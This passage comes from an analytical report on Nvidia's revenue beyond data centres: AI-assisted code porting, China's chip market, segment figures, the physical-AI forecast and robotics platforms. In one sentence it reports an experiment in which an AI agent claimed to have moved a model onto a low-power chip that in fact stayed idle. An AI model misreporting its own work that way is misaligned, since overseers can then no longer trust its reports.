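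Sun and colleagues chose small projects that fit on a single chip and let the agent give up if a project depended on a CUDA kernel it could not replace. Other experiments focus on the kernels themselves. *Kaizen* (2026) reports results for translating CUDA into OpenMP, a programming standard that works on several companies' chips. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) tests translation from PyTorch into HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) tests agents that write routines for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares systems that write faster code for Nvidia GPUs.

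| Experiment | Task | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| *Kaizen* | CUDA to OpenMP | 79% for the best specially trained model |
| *AMDKernelVault* | PyTorch to AMD's HIP | 24% for GPT-5, 34% for a small model trained on AMD code |
| *Beyond Scaling* | New routines for Ascend | 15% for an agent designed for CUDA, 85% for one that reuses what it learned on Ascend |
| *LLM4LLM* | Faster CUDA for Nvidia's A100 | 100% for the system CUDA-L1, with an average speed-up of 3.55 times |

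AI seems to write better code for Nvidia's chips than for its rivals', though the tasks differ too much for a ranking. The most likely reason is that programmers have published far more CUDA than HIP or Ascend code for models to learn from. Nvidia's head start in software therefore helps it even when AI writes the code. But the gap can shrink quickly. On Ascend, an agent that kept a record of what had worked passed nearly six times as many tests as the CUDA agent using the same language model. Current models also write much better code than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025.

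Nvidia can use the same tools to make its own chips faster. This keeps pressure on rivals but does not restore the lock-in, because hand-tuned CUDA code becomes less valuable as AI gets better at reproducing it.

The effect is smaller for robots. In the earlier invented example, AI would have to cut the small robot maker's porting bill by 90%, from $2 million to less than $200,000, before the company had reason to switch. Most of the remaining cost would be testing, which has to catch errors that produce no warning. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an AI agent reported moving a model to a low-power AI chip, although the chip had stayed idle. A similar mistake in a robot could make it react slowly or fall.

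### Governments that want their own suppliers

China shows how quickly a government can help to split the market. Nvidia supplied 55% of the accelerators shipped there in 2025. In the first half of 2026 its share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) reports that Huawei's shipments rose by 86% to 572,000, while Nvidia's fell by 44% to 678,000. Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, said in September that its Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, but Xu's claim may have become true since.

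Nvidia's losses in China owe more to government policy than to better rival chips. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes them to US restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips, and the approval Chinese companies need to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow. CUDA does little to keep customers who cannot get permission to buy Nvidia's chips. Huawei is also working on its software and wants its chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

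Nvidia has coped with the loss so far. It forecasts $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027, without assuming any sales of AI computing chips to Chinese data centres. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that Nvidia also still leads in training China's most advanced models.

Other governments will struggle to copy China. They would need chip designers, production capacity, software and enough domestic buyers to pay for them. Most have decided to fill national data centres with Nvidia's chips. Some may still insist on a domestic supplier for weapons or police cameras, where they worry most about foreign control and need fewer chips.

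A divided market would also protect Nvidia in some countries. The United States and its closest allies are unlikely to put Huawei's chips in their weapons or critical infrastructure, however cheap they become. Nvidia would have fewer customers worldwide but face less competition for the ones it kept.

### Intel and the smartphone

Intel was once as dominant in personal computers as Nvidia is in AI. In 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone, Intel made about four-fifths of PC processors. It had more money and better factories than any company that made phone chips, but it still failed in phones.

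Part of the reason was price. Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, told *The Atlantic* in 2013 that Intel had turned down Apple's offer to buy a phone chip because the price was below Intel's forecast cost. He said that the forecast had been wrong and that the iPhone sold about a hundred times as many units as anyone at Intel had predicted. In 2006 Intel had also sold its line of phone processors, which used designs from the British company Arm. It later tried to return with low-power versions of its PC chips, but its mobile division lost more than $7 billion in 2013 and 2014, partly because it subsidised tablet makers. Intel cancelled its main phone chips in 2016.

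Nvidia faces a similar temptation, since a cheap camera chip would earn it far less than the data-centre chips it cannot make fast enough.

The comparison with Intel fails on software, however. Intel's great advantage was that its processors ran Windows programs, which were useless on a phone. Developers wrote new apps for iPhones and Android phones, nearly all of which had Arm processors. Robot developers, by contrast, can run models and code from Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on a Jetson with few changes. Nvidia also entered robotics early, while Intel had no competitive phone chip until after Arm had become the standard.

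Intel's failure in phones did not damage its existing business for a long time. Its annual revenue rose from $38 billion in 2007 to $71 billion in 2018, because phone apps depend on data centres and Intel made most of the processors in them. Intel lost business later, when Apple used what it had learned from iPhone chips to replace Intel's processors in its Mac computers from 2020, and Amazon installed its own Arm-based processors in its data centres. *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, a 1999 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein, found that challengers seldom beat an established computer platform by attacking it directly, and that the dangerous ones first grew strong in a neighbouring market.

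Phones could produce such challengers because people bought more than a billion a year, and those sales paid for rapid improvements in chip design and manufacturing. Robots sell in far smaller numbers, so a company that follows Apple's route against Nvidia is more likely to start in phones, cars or custom data-centre chips.

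## How much revenue the new markets bring

When investors worried in August that AI spending was a bubble, Colette Kress said Nvidia was becoming less dependent on hyperscalers. She expected other buyers to make up "roughly half" of the data-centre business, according to Fortune (2026). Their share rose to 44% in the next quarter, from 31% a year earlier, which was close to her forecast. But robots, cars and other devices outside data centres contributed little to that increase.

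The table compares the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. The 2026 figures come from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, as summarised in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The 2025 figures come from a table that Nvidia revised in August.

| Segment | October 2025 quarter | October 2026 quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
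| Hyperscalers | $35.1 billion (62%) | $60.1 billion (52%) | 71% |
| Other clouds, industry and enterprise | $16.1 billion (28%) | $47.5 billion (41%) | 195% |
| Edge Computing | $5.8 billion (10%) | $8.2 billion (7%) | 42% |
| Total | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion | 103% |

Revenue from Edge Computing, Nvidia's name for everything it sells outside data centres, rose 42% in a year. That rise contributed only $2.4 billion of the $58.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia added, or about 4%. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, calls demand for AI infrastructure "the central determinant" of the company's results.

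Nvidia has instead diversified within its data-centre business. Chen (2026), in *Chart*, pointed out in August that sales to hyperscalers had become the slower-growing half of that business. In the October 2025 quarter, sales to other clouds, industry and enterprise were 6% higher than a year earlier. Their year-on-year growth then rose every quarter, to 29%, 91%, 138% and 195%.

Nvidia can move customers between the two groups, however. In the summer of 2026 it moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group because the company's business model had changed. Comparing the new table with Nvidia's previous one puts that company's purchases at about $8.4 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Edge Computing brought in $5.8 billion that quarter, so this one data-centre customer spent more with Nvidia than all its PC, car and robot customers combined.

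### What Edge Computing includes

Nvidia describes this segment as devices for "agentic and physical AI". It covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robotics, cars and AI-RAN base stations, which are mobile-phone masts that can also run AI. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) labels it "Gaming, devices, automotive".

Gaming brings in most of the revenue in the segment Nvidia now calls Edge Computing. Nvidia reported the segment's businesses separately until early 2026, and in the October 2025 quarter gaming and AI PCs brought in $4.3 billion, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. That was about three-quarters of the segment's revenue. NVIDIA (2025) reported another $760 million from workstations and other professional graphics products and $592 million from cars. Cars accounted for about a tenth of the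 segment's revenue and 1% of the company's.

Since Nvidia merged the lines, outsiders cannot tell how much of the segment's growth comes from robots. For the July 2026 quarter, NVIDIA (2026) listed a new chip for Windows PCs, a desktop AI computer, a design for a humanoid robot and a platform for robotaxis among the segment's highlights. Any of these, or ordinary demand for gaming cards, could have contributed to the increase.

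### What the $10 billion counts

Nvidia attributes $10 billion a year to physical AI, its name for AI in robots, cars and other machines. That equals more than a third of Edge Computing's revenue over the last four quarters, which was about $28 billion, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the revenue from gaming and PCs.

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion, of which data centres brought in $193.7 billion and gaming $16.0 billion, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026). Everything else brought in about $6.2 billion. Workstations accounted for roughly $1.4 billion of that in just two of the four quarters, so cars, robots and all other products brought in less than $5 billion. Yet *Physical AI Is Less Than 3% of Nvidia's Revenue* puts physical AI at more than $6 billion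 for the year. Unless Nvidia counts nearly every workstation as physical AI, its estimate must include some data-centre sales, such as servers on which carmakers train driving software.

Nvidia's figures for cars have a similar gap. In 2025 it expected its automotive business to reach $5 billion that year, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia believes physical AI systems are a $50 trillion market opportunity*, but its reported automotive revenue was then running at about $2.4 billion a year. The difference is probably data-centre equipment that carmakers bought.

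But the $10 billion can hardly include all such equipment. The car industry's spending of $8 billion on systems for its own premises and $2.4 billion on computers inside cars would exceed that total, leaving nothing for robots or drones. Traderzeitung's *NVIDIA* (2026) describes the estimate as covering robotics, autonomous driving and physical AI, but this doesn't show which equipment Nvidia counts.

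The $10 billion is therefore best understood as a rough measure of how much these industries spend with Nvidia. Sales of chips that go into machines are probably much smaller.

### Growing tenfold in a decade

Jensen Huang's forecast of $100 billion within ten years implies an annual growth rate *g* such that

**$10 billion × (1 + *g*)¹⁰ = $100 billion**

If physical AI revenue grew about 26% a year, it would reach $32 billion after five years, and more than two-thirds of the decade's increase would come in the last five years.

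This is slow by Nvidia's recent standards. Physical AI already seems to have grown faster, from somewhat more than $6 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026 to about $10 billion by August. In November Kress raised the company's forecast for total revenue growth in the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If Nvidia also meets its forecast for the current quarter, its revenue that year would be about $740 billion. Physical AI, which Nvidia presents as its next great market, would bring in less than $13 billion if it grew at 26%, and its share of revenue would fall to 1.7%, from 3.3% in the four quarters to July 2026.

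A 26% growth rate may still be hard to sustain for ten years. To earn $100 billion a year from Jetson modules, Nvidia would have to sell 33 million of them at $3,000 each, the price of its best module. By comparison, around 90 million motor vehicles are built worldwide each year. The Nightly reported that Kress expects robotaxi fleets to grow from thousands of vehicles in 2025 to millions over the next decade. At the Jetson price, a million new robotaxis a year would bring in only $3 billion. A robotaxi's computer may well cost several times as much, but Nvidia would probably still need large data-centre sales to robot and car companies to reach $100 billion.

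Deepu Talla, Nvidia's vice-president for robotics, said in November that self-driving cars and mobile warehouse robots had entered early commercial use, but that general-purpose humanoids still needed considerable research, according to Kwon (2026) of the Korean news site inews24. Cars and warehouse robots will therefore have to provide most of the growth at first.

### If data-centre revenue falls

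If Huang's forecast comes true, how much it protects Nvidia will depend on what happens to the data-centre business in the meantime. The next table starts from Nvidia's revenue in the four quarters to October 2026, which was $362 billion, including $334 billion from data centres. It assumes that half of today's $10 billion from physical AI is counted in the data-centre segment and half in the other segment, and that sales of gaming and other devices stay the same. A different split would change the shares in the table by less than one percentage point.

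| Scenario | Physical AI | All other revenue | Physical AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four quarters | $10 billion | $352 billion | 3% |
| Data-centre revenue halves now | $10 billion | $187 billion | 5% |
| In ten years, data-centre revenue unchanged | $100 billion | $352 billion | 22% |
| In ten years, data-centre revenue halved | $100 billion | $187 billion | 35% |
| In ten years, data-centre revenue doubled | $100 billion | $681 billion | 13% |

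At 22% or 35% of sales, physical AI would be a major business. If data-centre revenue had halved by then, the extra $90 billion from physical AI would replace a little more than half of the lost revenue, and Nvidia's total revenue would still be about a fifth lower than it is now.

The main weakness of the argument is timing. Cloud spending could fall within a year, while revenue from physical AI would take ten years to reach $100 billion. At 26% annual growth, physical AI would add $2.6 billion in the first year, less than 2% of what Nvidia would lose if its data-centre revenue halved. Replacing the whole loss would take more than twelve years.

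Diversification has protected Nvidia's revenue before. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, gaming revenue fell by 27% after a pandemic boom, but data-centre revenue rose by 41% and total revenue stayed at about $27 billion. The two businesses were similar in size, so growth in one could offset a slump in the other. Today the data-centre business is twelve times as large as Nvidia's other businesses combined, and no plausible rise in device sales could offset a slump in it.

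Revenue from devices may also be less profitable. S&P Global (2026) reports a gross margin in the July quarter of 58% for gaming and 75% for the whole company. Nvidia doesn't publish a margin for robots or cars. If theirs is like gaming's, $100 billion in sales would produce as much gross profit as $78 billion from data centres.

Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, and now exceed its revenue for the last four quarters. If data-centre orders collapsed, Nvidia would have to cancel, renegotiate or pay for much of this supply, and robots could use very little of it.

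### Sales to robot makers and armies inside the data-centre figures

Nvidia's accounts can also understate revenue from the new markets. If a robot company trains its models on its own Nvidia servers, Nvidia records the sale under industry and enterprise. If the company rents the same servers from Amazon, Nvidia records the sale under hyperscalers. The same is true of an army that analyses drone video in a data centre. In *Q4 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*, Kress mentioned physical AI applications while explaining the growth in data-centre sales.

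These hidden sales could be larger than the visible ones. The segment covering other clouds, industry and enterprise brought in about $140 billion over the last four quarters. If robot makers, carmakers and armed forces accounted for a tenth of that, the total would be $14 billion, more than Nvidia's entire estimate for physical AI. The tenth is illustrative, but the car industry's $8 billion alone equals about 7% of the segment's revenue in the year to July.

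This helps the case for diversification only if the buyers would not otherwise have needed Nvidia's chips and would keep buying when technology companies cut back. It also makes the forecast harder to check, because Nvidia could reach $100 billion by selling more robot modules, selling more training servers to carmakers, or counting more of its existing data-centre customers as physical AI companies. Readers could answer most of these questions if Nvidia published separate figures for chips inside machines and chips in data centres.

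### Whether the new demand would survive a fall in AI investment

Many robot companies spend investors' money rather than income from customers. The Robot Report noted that Rev Lebaredian, an Nvidia vice-president, put investment in humanoid robots at $20 billion. Skild AI has raised $1.4 billion for its robot control model, according to Parekh. In August, Figure had only recently built its 1,000th robot. If each of Figure's robots contained a $3,000 Jetson, Nvidia would have earned about $3 million from all of them. Start-ups like these can spend far more than that on training, but they would have to cut that spending quickly if investors lost interest in AI.

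Nvidia is one of those investors. It bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, compared with $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025. Gains on its shareholdings came to $23.7 billion, about a sixth of its profit before tax. In a slump, Nvidia could lose chip sales and investment gains together, just when its robotics customers most needed new funding. It has also announced plans with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. That money would support demand for as long as investors were willing to provide it.

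Robotaxis have richer backers, but they also depend partly on the data-centre boom. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company and Zoox to Amazon. If disappointing AI investments forced the parent companies to cut spending, they could expand their taxi fleets as well as their data centres more slowly.

Established carmakers and factory owners are less exposed to a crash in AI shares, because they buy chips to make or improve products that already sell, and pay for them mostly out of ordinary income. Their demand would depend more on car sales, interest rates and the wider economy, although a crash large enough to cause a recession would reduce it too. Military demand is probably the most resistant, because governments set defence budgets according to threats and politics, and often commit money to programmes for years. How much this protects Nvidia depends on how many chips armed forces buy.

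## Robotics

Nvidia sells or gives away almost everything a company needs to build a robot's control system, from the simulator to the computer inside the machine. In June 2026 it launched the Isaac GR00T Reference Humanoid Robot, which combines these products (NVIDIA, 2026). Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, supplies the body, and Sharpa, a company in Singapore, supplies the hands. Nvidia provides a Jetson Thor T5000 module to run the robot, as well as software to teach it new tasks.

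The robot is for research, and Nvidia named Stanford, ETH Zurich, UC San Diego and the non-profit institute Ai2 as early users. Unitree planned to start selling it in late 2026. The German company Agile Robots has a similar robot that uses Nvidia's software and a Thor module. It expects to make 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027, according to TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026). Even if it made 2,000 and each contained a $3,000 Thor module, Nvidia would earn only $6 million from the modules.

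Nvidia's main aim is probably to set a standard. eWeek's *Nvidia, Unitree, and Sharpa Launch New Humanoid Robot for Physical AI Research* suggests that the company wants to provide the software, workflow and reference hardware for humanoid research as well as the chips. CUDA spread in a similar way, through researchers who built on one another's code.

### From simulation to a working robot

Suppose a laboratory wants the Unitree robot to pack small parts into boxes. It first creates virtual copies of the robot, a bench and some parts in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. A physics engine called Newton, which Nvidia developed with Google DeepMind and Disney, calculates what happens when the robot's finger touches a part.

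The laboratory then needs examples of the task. Language models learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of robot movements. The usual solution is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task while software records how each joint moves. Liu Junhong (2026) writes in *具身智能规模化前夜，NVIDIA在修一条所有人都要走的路*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet 光锥智能, that this is too slow and expensive to supply the data that models need.

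Nvidia's software turns a few recorded demonstrations into many. It changes the positions of the objects, works out new movements and keeps the attempts that succeed in simulation. Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, can then make the simulated images look real and vary the lighting and surfaces. In 2025 Nvidia said it had generated 780,000 artificial demonstrations in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human work. Adding them to real recordings improved its robot model's performance by 40%.

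Nvidia also promotes a method called EgoScale, in which people wear a camera while they do ordinary manual work. Recording this data is cheap because it doesn't require a robot. But Liu notes that accurately converting a person's movements into those of a particular robot is costly, and that rare situations will still be missing from the data.

The laboratory can start from GR00T, a base model offered by Nvidia, instead of training a model from nothing. GR00T's vision-language model interprets the camera images and an instruction such as "put the bolts in the box", and a second, faster part turns the result into joint movements. In the first version, from March 2025, the vision-language model ran ten times a second and the faster part produced 120 movements a second. The newer N1.7 version can divide a long job into smaller tasks and control individual fingers, and its licence allows commercial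 use.

Training takes place in a data centre. The laboratory fine-tunes GR00T by continuing its training on examples of the laboratory's own robot and task. This takes much less computing than building the base model, which was itself cheap by the standards of language models. Nvidia used about 50,000 hours of H100 time for the main training of the first GR00T, which would cost $100,000 to $150,000 to rent at $2 to $3 an hour. For walking and balance, developers use another program, Isaac Lab, in which thousands of virtual robots try different movements and the software gives higher scores to those that stay upright.

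Finally, engineers compress the model, for example by storing its weights as shorter numbers, and install it on the Jetson module. The module has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws 40 to 130 watts. The robot's battery holds 0.972 kilowatt-hours and lasts about three hours, so the robot uses about 324 watts on average. At full power the module would account for 40% of that.

### Where a developer can change supplier

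Researchers can use all or part of Nvidia's platform and keep control of their data. Nvidia's robot software is mostly free, and Liu points out that a company can sell robots that use GR00T without paying Nvidia for the model. Nvidia makes its money on the hardware, so its position depends on how closely each step is tied to its chips.

| Step | Nvidia's product | Possible alternative | Main cost of changing |
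|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Isaac Sim, Newton | MuJoCo, from Google DeepMind | Rebuilding virtual robots and scenes |
| Artificial data | Cosmos | Another video model, or more real recordings | Generating and checking new data |
| Base model | GR00T | π0, from Physical Intelligence, or the company's own | Fine-tuning and testing again |
| Training | Data-centre GPUs | Google's TPUs or AMD's GPUs | Converting the training code |
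| Running the robot | Jetson | Qualcomm, Intel, AMD or a Chinese chip | Converting the model, redesigning the electronics, repeating safety tests |

Nvidia's robot simulator, Isaac Sim, is free but ties developers to the company's chips. It needs an Nvidia GPU with units for ray tracing, a technique for drawing realistic light. MuJoCo, another free simulator, has a version that runs on AMD's and Google's chips. A new laboratory could start with MuJoCo at no extra cost, but one already using Isaac Sim would have to rebuild its scenes and check that skills learned in them still worked on the real robot. If the move took two engineers six months, at $200,000 a year each, it would cost $200,000.

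The base model is easier to replace. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, released π0 in 2025, and developers can fine-tune it on a single powerful graphics card. They can reuse the demonstrations they have already collected, although they may need to change the format. Several large robot companies also build their own models. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, uses Nvidia's Cosmos, Isaac and GR00T, but Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that AgiBot is also developing a base model called GO-3. Galbot, another Chinese company, has its own models for industrial work. Amazon has built a model with 62 billion parameters that already runs on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

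Sun and colleagues found that moving the training code can also be cheap for small research projects. The module inside the robot is usually the most expensive part to replace, because a manufacturer has to port its software and repeat the safety approval. A university with three robots needs no such approval, but it would gain little by saving a few hundred dollars on each. Lock-in is therefore weaker in models and training than in simulation and the finished robot.

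### Nvidia's 69% share

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication with its own research group, estimates that Nvidia will have 69% of the market for computing chips in AI robots in 2026, followed by Intel with 11%, Qualcomm with 5% and AMD with 2% (Liao, 2026). The published summary doesn't name the companies that make up the other 13%. *Nvidia dominates AI robot chips with 69% market share* (Liao, 2026) attributes the company's lead mainly to its software.

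The summary also doesn't define an AI robot or specify whether the shares are of revenue or of the number of chips, and the two can differ widely. In a hypothetical market with 10 research robots that each contain a $3,000 Nvidia module and 90 simpler robots that each contain a $100 chip from another company, Nvidia would have 77% of the revenue but only 10% of the chips.

DIGITIMES's estimate that Nvidia has a 69% share must either measure revenue or cover only some kinds of robot. People buy about 20 million robot vacuum cleaners a year, most with cheap processors from other companies, so Nvidia could not supply 69% of the chips in all robots.

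Intel's share suggests that DIGITIMES counts ordinary processors as well as AI accelerators. Unitree's older H1 humanoid, for instance, came with Intel Core processors as standard. It is less clear whether DIGITIMES counts chips that robot makers design for themselves. Leaving them out would raise Nvidia's share, just as leaving out Google's TPUs raises its share of the data-centre market.

DIGITIMES's figure of 69% for Nvidia's share is good evidence that the company leads, but one year's figure can't show whether customers are locked in. Showing that would require comparable shares for several years, with new customers separated from existing ones.

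### China's humanoids

Barclays estimates that about 85% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025 were Chinese (Fortune, 2026). AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 that year, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to the research firm Omdia.

Analysts disagree about how many humanoid robots China has shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares counts by Counterpoint Research, Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance for the first half of 2026. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) adds one from IDC, and Liu cites an even higher figure from a Chinese industry report.

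| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | World |
| IDC | More than 19,000 | China, 77.9% of the world total |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Industry report cited by Liu | More than 40,000 | China |

The highest count of humanoids for China is twice the lowest for the whole world, possibly because some analysts include robots with wheels instead of legs. Estimates of China's share also vary. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a much higher figure than IDC's 77.9%, perhaps because IDC counted robots delivered in China rather than robots made there. In Counterpoint's ranking, the five largest makers are all Chinese and together shipped 86% of the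 world's humanoids.

Many of these companies use Nvidia's modules, which US export rules restrict less than its best data-centre chips. Unitree, AgiBot, Galbot and UBTECH were among the first Chinese companies to adopt Jetson Thor in 2025.

Some Chinese commentators want China to end its dependence on Nvidia in robotics. In *Balancing robot brawn with robot brains*, an opinion article in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, Lan (2026) calls Nvidia's partnership with Unitree both an opportunity and a "wake-up call". Lan writes that 90% of the core components in Unitree's planned humanoids will be Chinese, but that Nvidia controls the computing chips and simulation in the new reference robot. Lan fears that robotics will follow personal computers and smartphones, where Chinese manufacturers took the risks of making hardware while American companies controlled the most profitable parts.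 Lan proposes that China develop its own robot software faster.

Lan also compares the new robot to Android, because developers could use it as a common base for many kinds of work. The comparison makes Nvidia's platform sound more open than it is, because Android runs on chips from many companies while Isaac Sim needs Nvidia's.

### Chinese chips in robots

Unitree already sells humanoids without an Nvidia module. The basic version of its G1 has an eight-core processor, and only the version for developers adds Nvidia's Jetson module. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, took a G1 apart in 2025 and identified the main processor as the RK3588 from Rockchip, a Chinese chipmaker. Counterpoint says the G1 made up most of the 7,000 or more humanoids that Unitree shipped in the first half of 2026, so thousands of robots probably contain Rockchip's processor.

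The RK3588 can keep a robot walking and play back a dance, but a researcher who wants to run a large model on the robot still needs the Jetson or another powerful computer. The RK3588's AI unit performs about 6 trillion operations a second, compared with roughly 500 trillion ordinary 8-bit operations for Thor.

Price may push makers towards the simpler chip. Lan says Unitree can offer humanoids for about $10,000, and a $3,000 module would account for 30% of that price. Makers of cheap robots have good reason to leave the module out unless the buyer needs it.

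D-Robotics, a Chinese company that grew out of the car-chip maker Horizon Robotics, is trying to compete at both ends of the market. It said in 2025 that it had shipped more than five million of its Sunrise robot chips. Many went into household robots such as vacuum cleaners, so the total is weak evidence of its success in humanoids. Its newer S600 computer is a more direct rival to Thor, with an advertised speed of 560 trillion 8-bit operations a second. But D-Robotics would also have to match Nvidia's simulator and libraries, or make its chip work well with them.

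The carmaker Xpeng has completely replaced Nvidia's chips in its own humanoid robot, Iron. The version it presented in November 2025 has three of the Turing chips that Xpeng designed for its cars. Xpeng says that together they can perform 2,250 trillion operations a second. This shows that a Chinese company can design a chip for an advanced humanoid, although Xpeng has not yet sold the robot in numbers comparable to AgiBot's or Unitree's.

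TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026) finds that Chinese makers are speeding up their switch to local components. It forecasts that the market for humanoid chips, including power, sensor and communication chips, will reach 105.7 billion yuan (about $16 billion) by 2035. Even if Nvidia won all of it, humanoid chips would provide less than a sixth of the $100 billion that Jensen Huang hopes to earn from physical AI.

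### Tesla, Qualcomm and AMD

Tesla could be a bigger problem for Nvidia than any Chinese chipmaker. Its Optimus humanoid doesn't need Nvidia's Jetson because it uses the same family of Tesla-designed chips as Tesla's cars. Tesla can spread the design cost over more than 1.5 million cars a year. Liu reports that Tesla plans to be able to build more than 2,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2026. At that rate it would make over 100,000 a year, twice as many humanoids as Counterpoint expects all companies to ship in 2026.

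Tesla, however, shipped a few hundred humanoids at most in 2025, and HumanoidMegaHub's December headlines put the first Optimus shipments to customers in 2027. Few robot start-ups could afford to design a chip as Tesla has. AgiBot had built only 20,000 robots by September, and its revenue for the first half of the year was about $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

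Start-ups can still switch to another supplier. Qualcomm launched a processor for humanoids in January 2026 and announced that it was working with Figure on future robot computers. Nvidia has invested in Figure, but that has not stopped the start-up from considering a rival.

In September, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, the largest purchase in this field. KSL's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet* reports that the deal should close by the end of 2026. World Labs develops world models rather than robot chips. These models learn from video and other data how objects look and move in three dimensions. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, gives the example of predicting how a ball bounces.

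World Labs could therefore give AMD an alternative to Cosmos. The two companies had worked together since 2025 to train and run World Labs' models efficiently on AMD's GPUs. AMD also expects the research to help it decide what future chips need to do. In December it also bought Robotec.ai, which makes simulation software for robots and other autonomous machines (Gibson, 2026, *AMD acquires Robotec.ai*).

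These purchases let AMD compete at nearly every step of robot development, but it has few robot customers so far. The price of World Labs was about four-fifths of what Nvidia earns from physical AI in a year, so AMD must expect the market to grow a great deal or plan to use world models for much more than robots. The purchases will weaken Nvidia's lock-in if developers who use AMD's simulation tools also put AMD's chips in their robots.

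### How many robots do useful work

More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or data production, according to Counterpoint. In data production, people operate robots to record examples for training other robots. About 19% went to services, such as guiding visitors or fetching medicines in a pharmacy. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots worldwide.

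TechNode's report on the Smart Analytics Global count gives a more optimistic picture, with over 70% of humanoids in "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category could include robots hired to dance at shop openings. Revenue figures for 2025 are closer to Counterpoint's shipment figures. Entertainment brought in 26% of humanoid sales revenue that year and data production 22%, compared with 17% for manufacturing and 6% for logistics (Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*).

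Even the 4,000 factory and warehouse robots may not all do a full job. At the 2026 World Robot Conference in China, Liu saw robots sort goods, fold clothes and make coffee, but few worked reliably, and engineers stood nearby to adjust them. Many robots supposedly in real use still depended on remote operators. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's chief executive, told the conference that factories had not widely adopted humanoids because the robots were less efficient than people and coped badly with unfamiliar situations.

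The market is changing quickly, though. Humanoid shipments rose to more than 16,000 in the third quarter, with most of the growth coming from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Hsiao's *Nvidia unveils Thor-based modules for robots and edge AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia introduced more Thor-based modules in July for robots entering commercial use.

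Researchers want a powerful computer with familiar software, and Nvidia's Jetson computers offer both. A robot that performs a fixed dance can use a much cheaper chip. Factory owners will compare the cost of a robot with the work it does, so they will pay for Jetson Thor only if a larger model makes the robot noticeably more useful. Nvidia will benefit if models keep growing and must run inside the robot, but it will lose much of its advantage if developers manage to compress them onto cheap chips.

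Humanoid robots will bring Nvidia little revenue for now. Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026. If 50,000 humanoids each contained a $3,000 Nvidia module, the company would take in $150 million, about 0.04% of its revenue over the last four quarters.

Other kinds of robot already do far more work than humanoids. Factories installed 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Most repeat programmed movements and don't need a powerful AI chip, but some could use one to recognise and handle unfamiliar objects. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses. If it put Jetson modules in a tenth of them, Nvidia would sell twice as many modules as it would by supplying every humanoid Counterpoint expects in 2026.

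## Surveillance

Security cameras sell in far greater numbers than robots. Manufacturers shipped about 290 million network cameras in 2024, and camera makers bought 128 million chips with built-in AI, nearly ten times as many as in 2020. But these chips cost about $2.50 each on average, and Nvidia sells few if any of them. Its surveillance business is mainly in the servers that search the video.

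### Where the computing takes place

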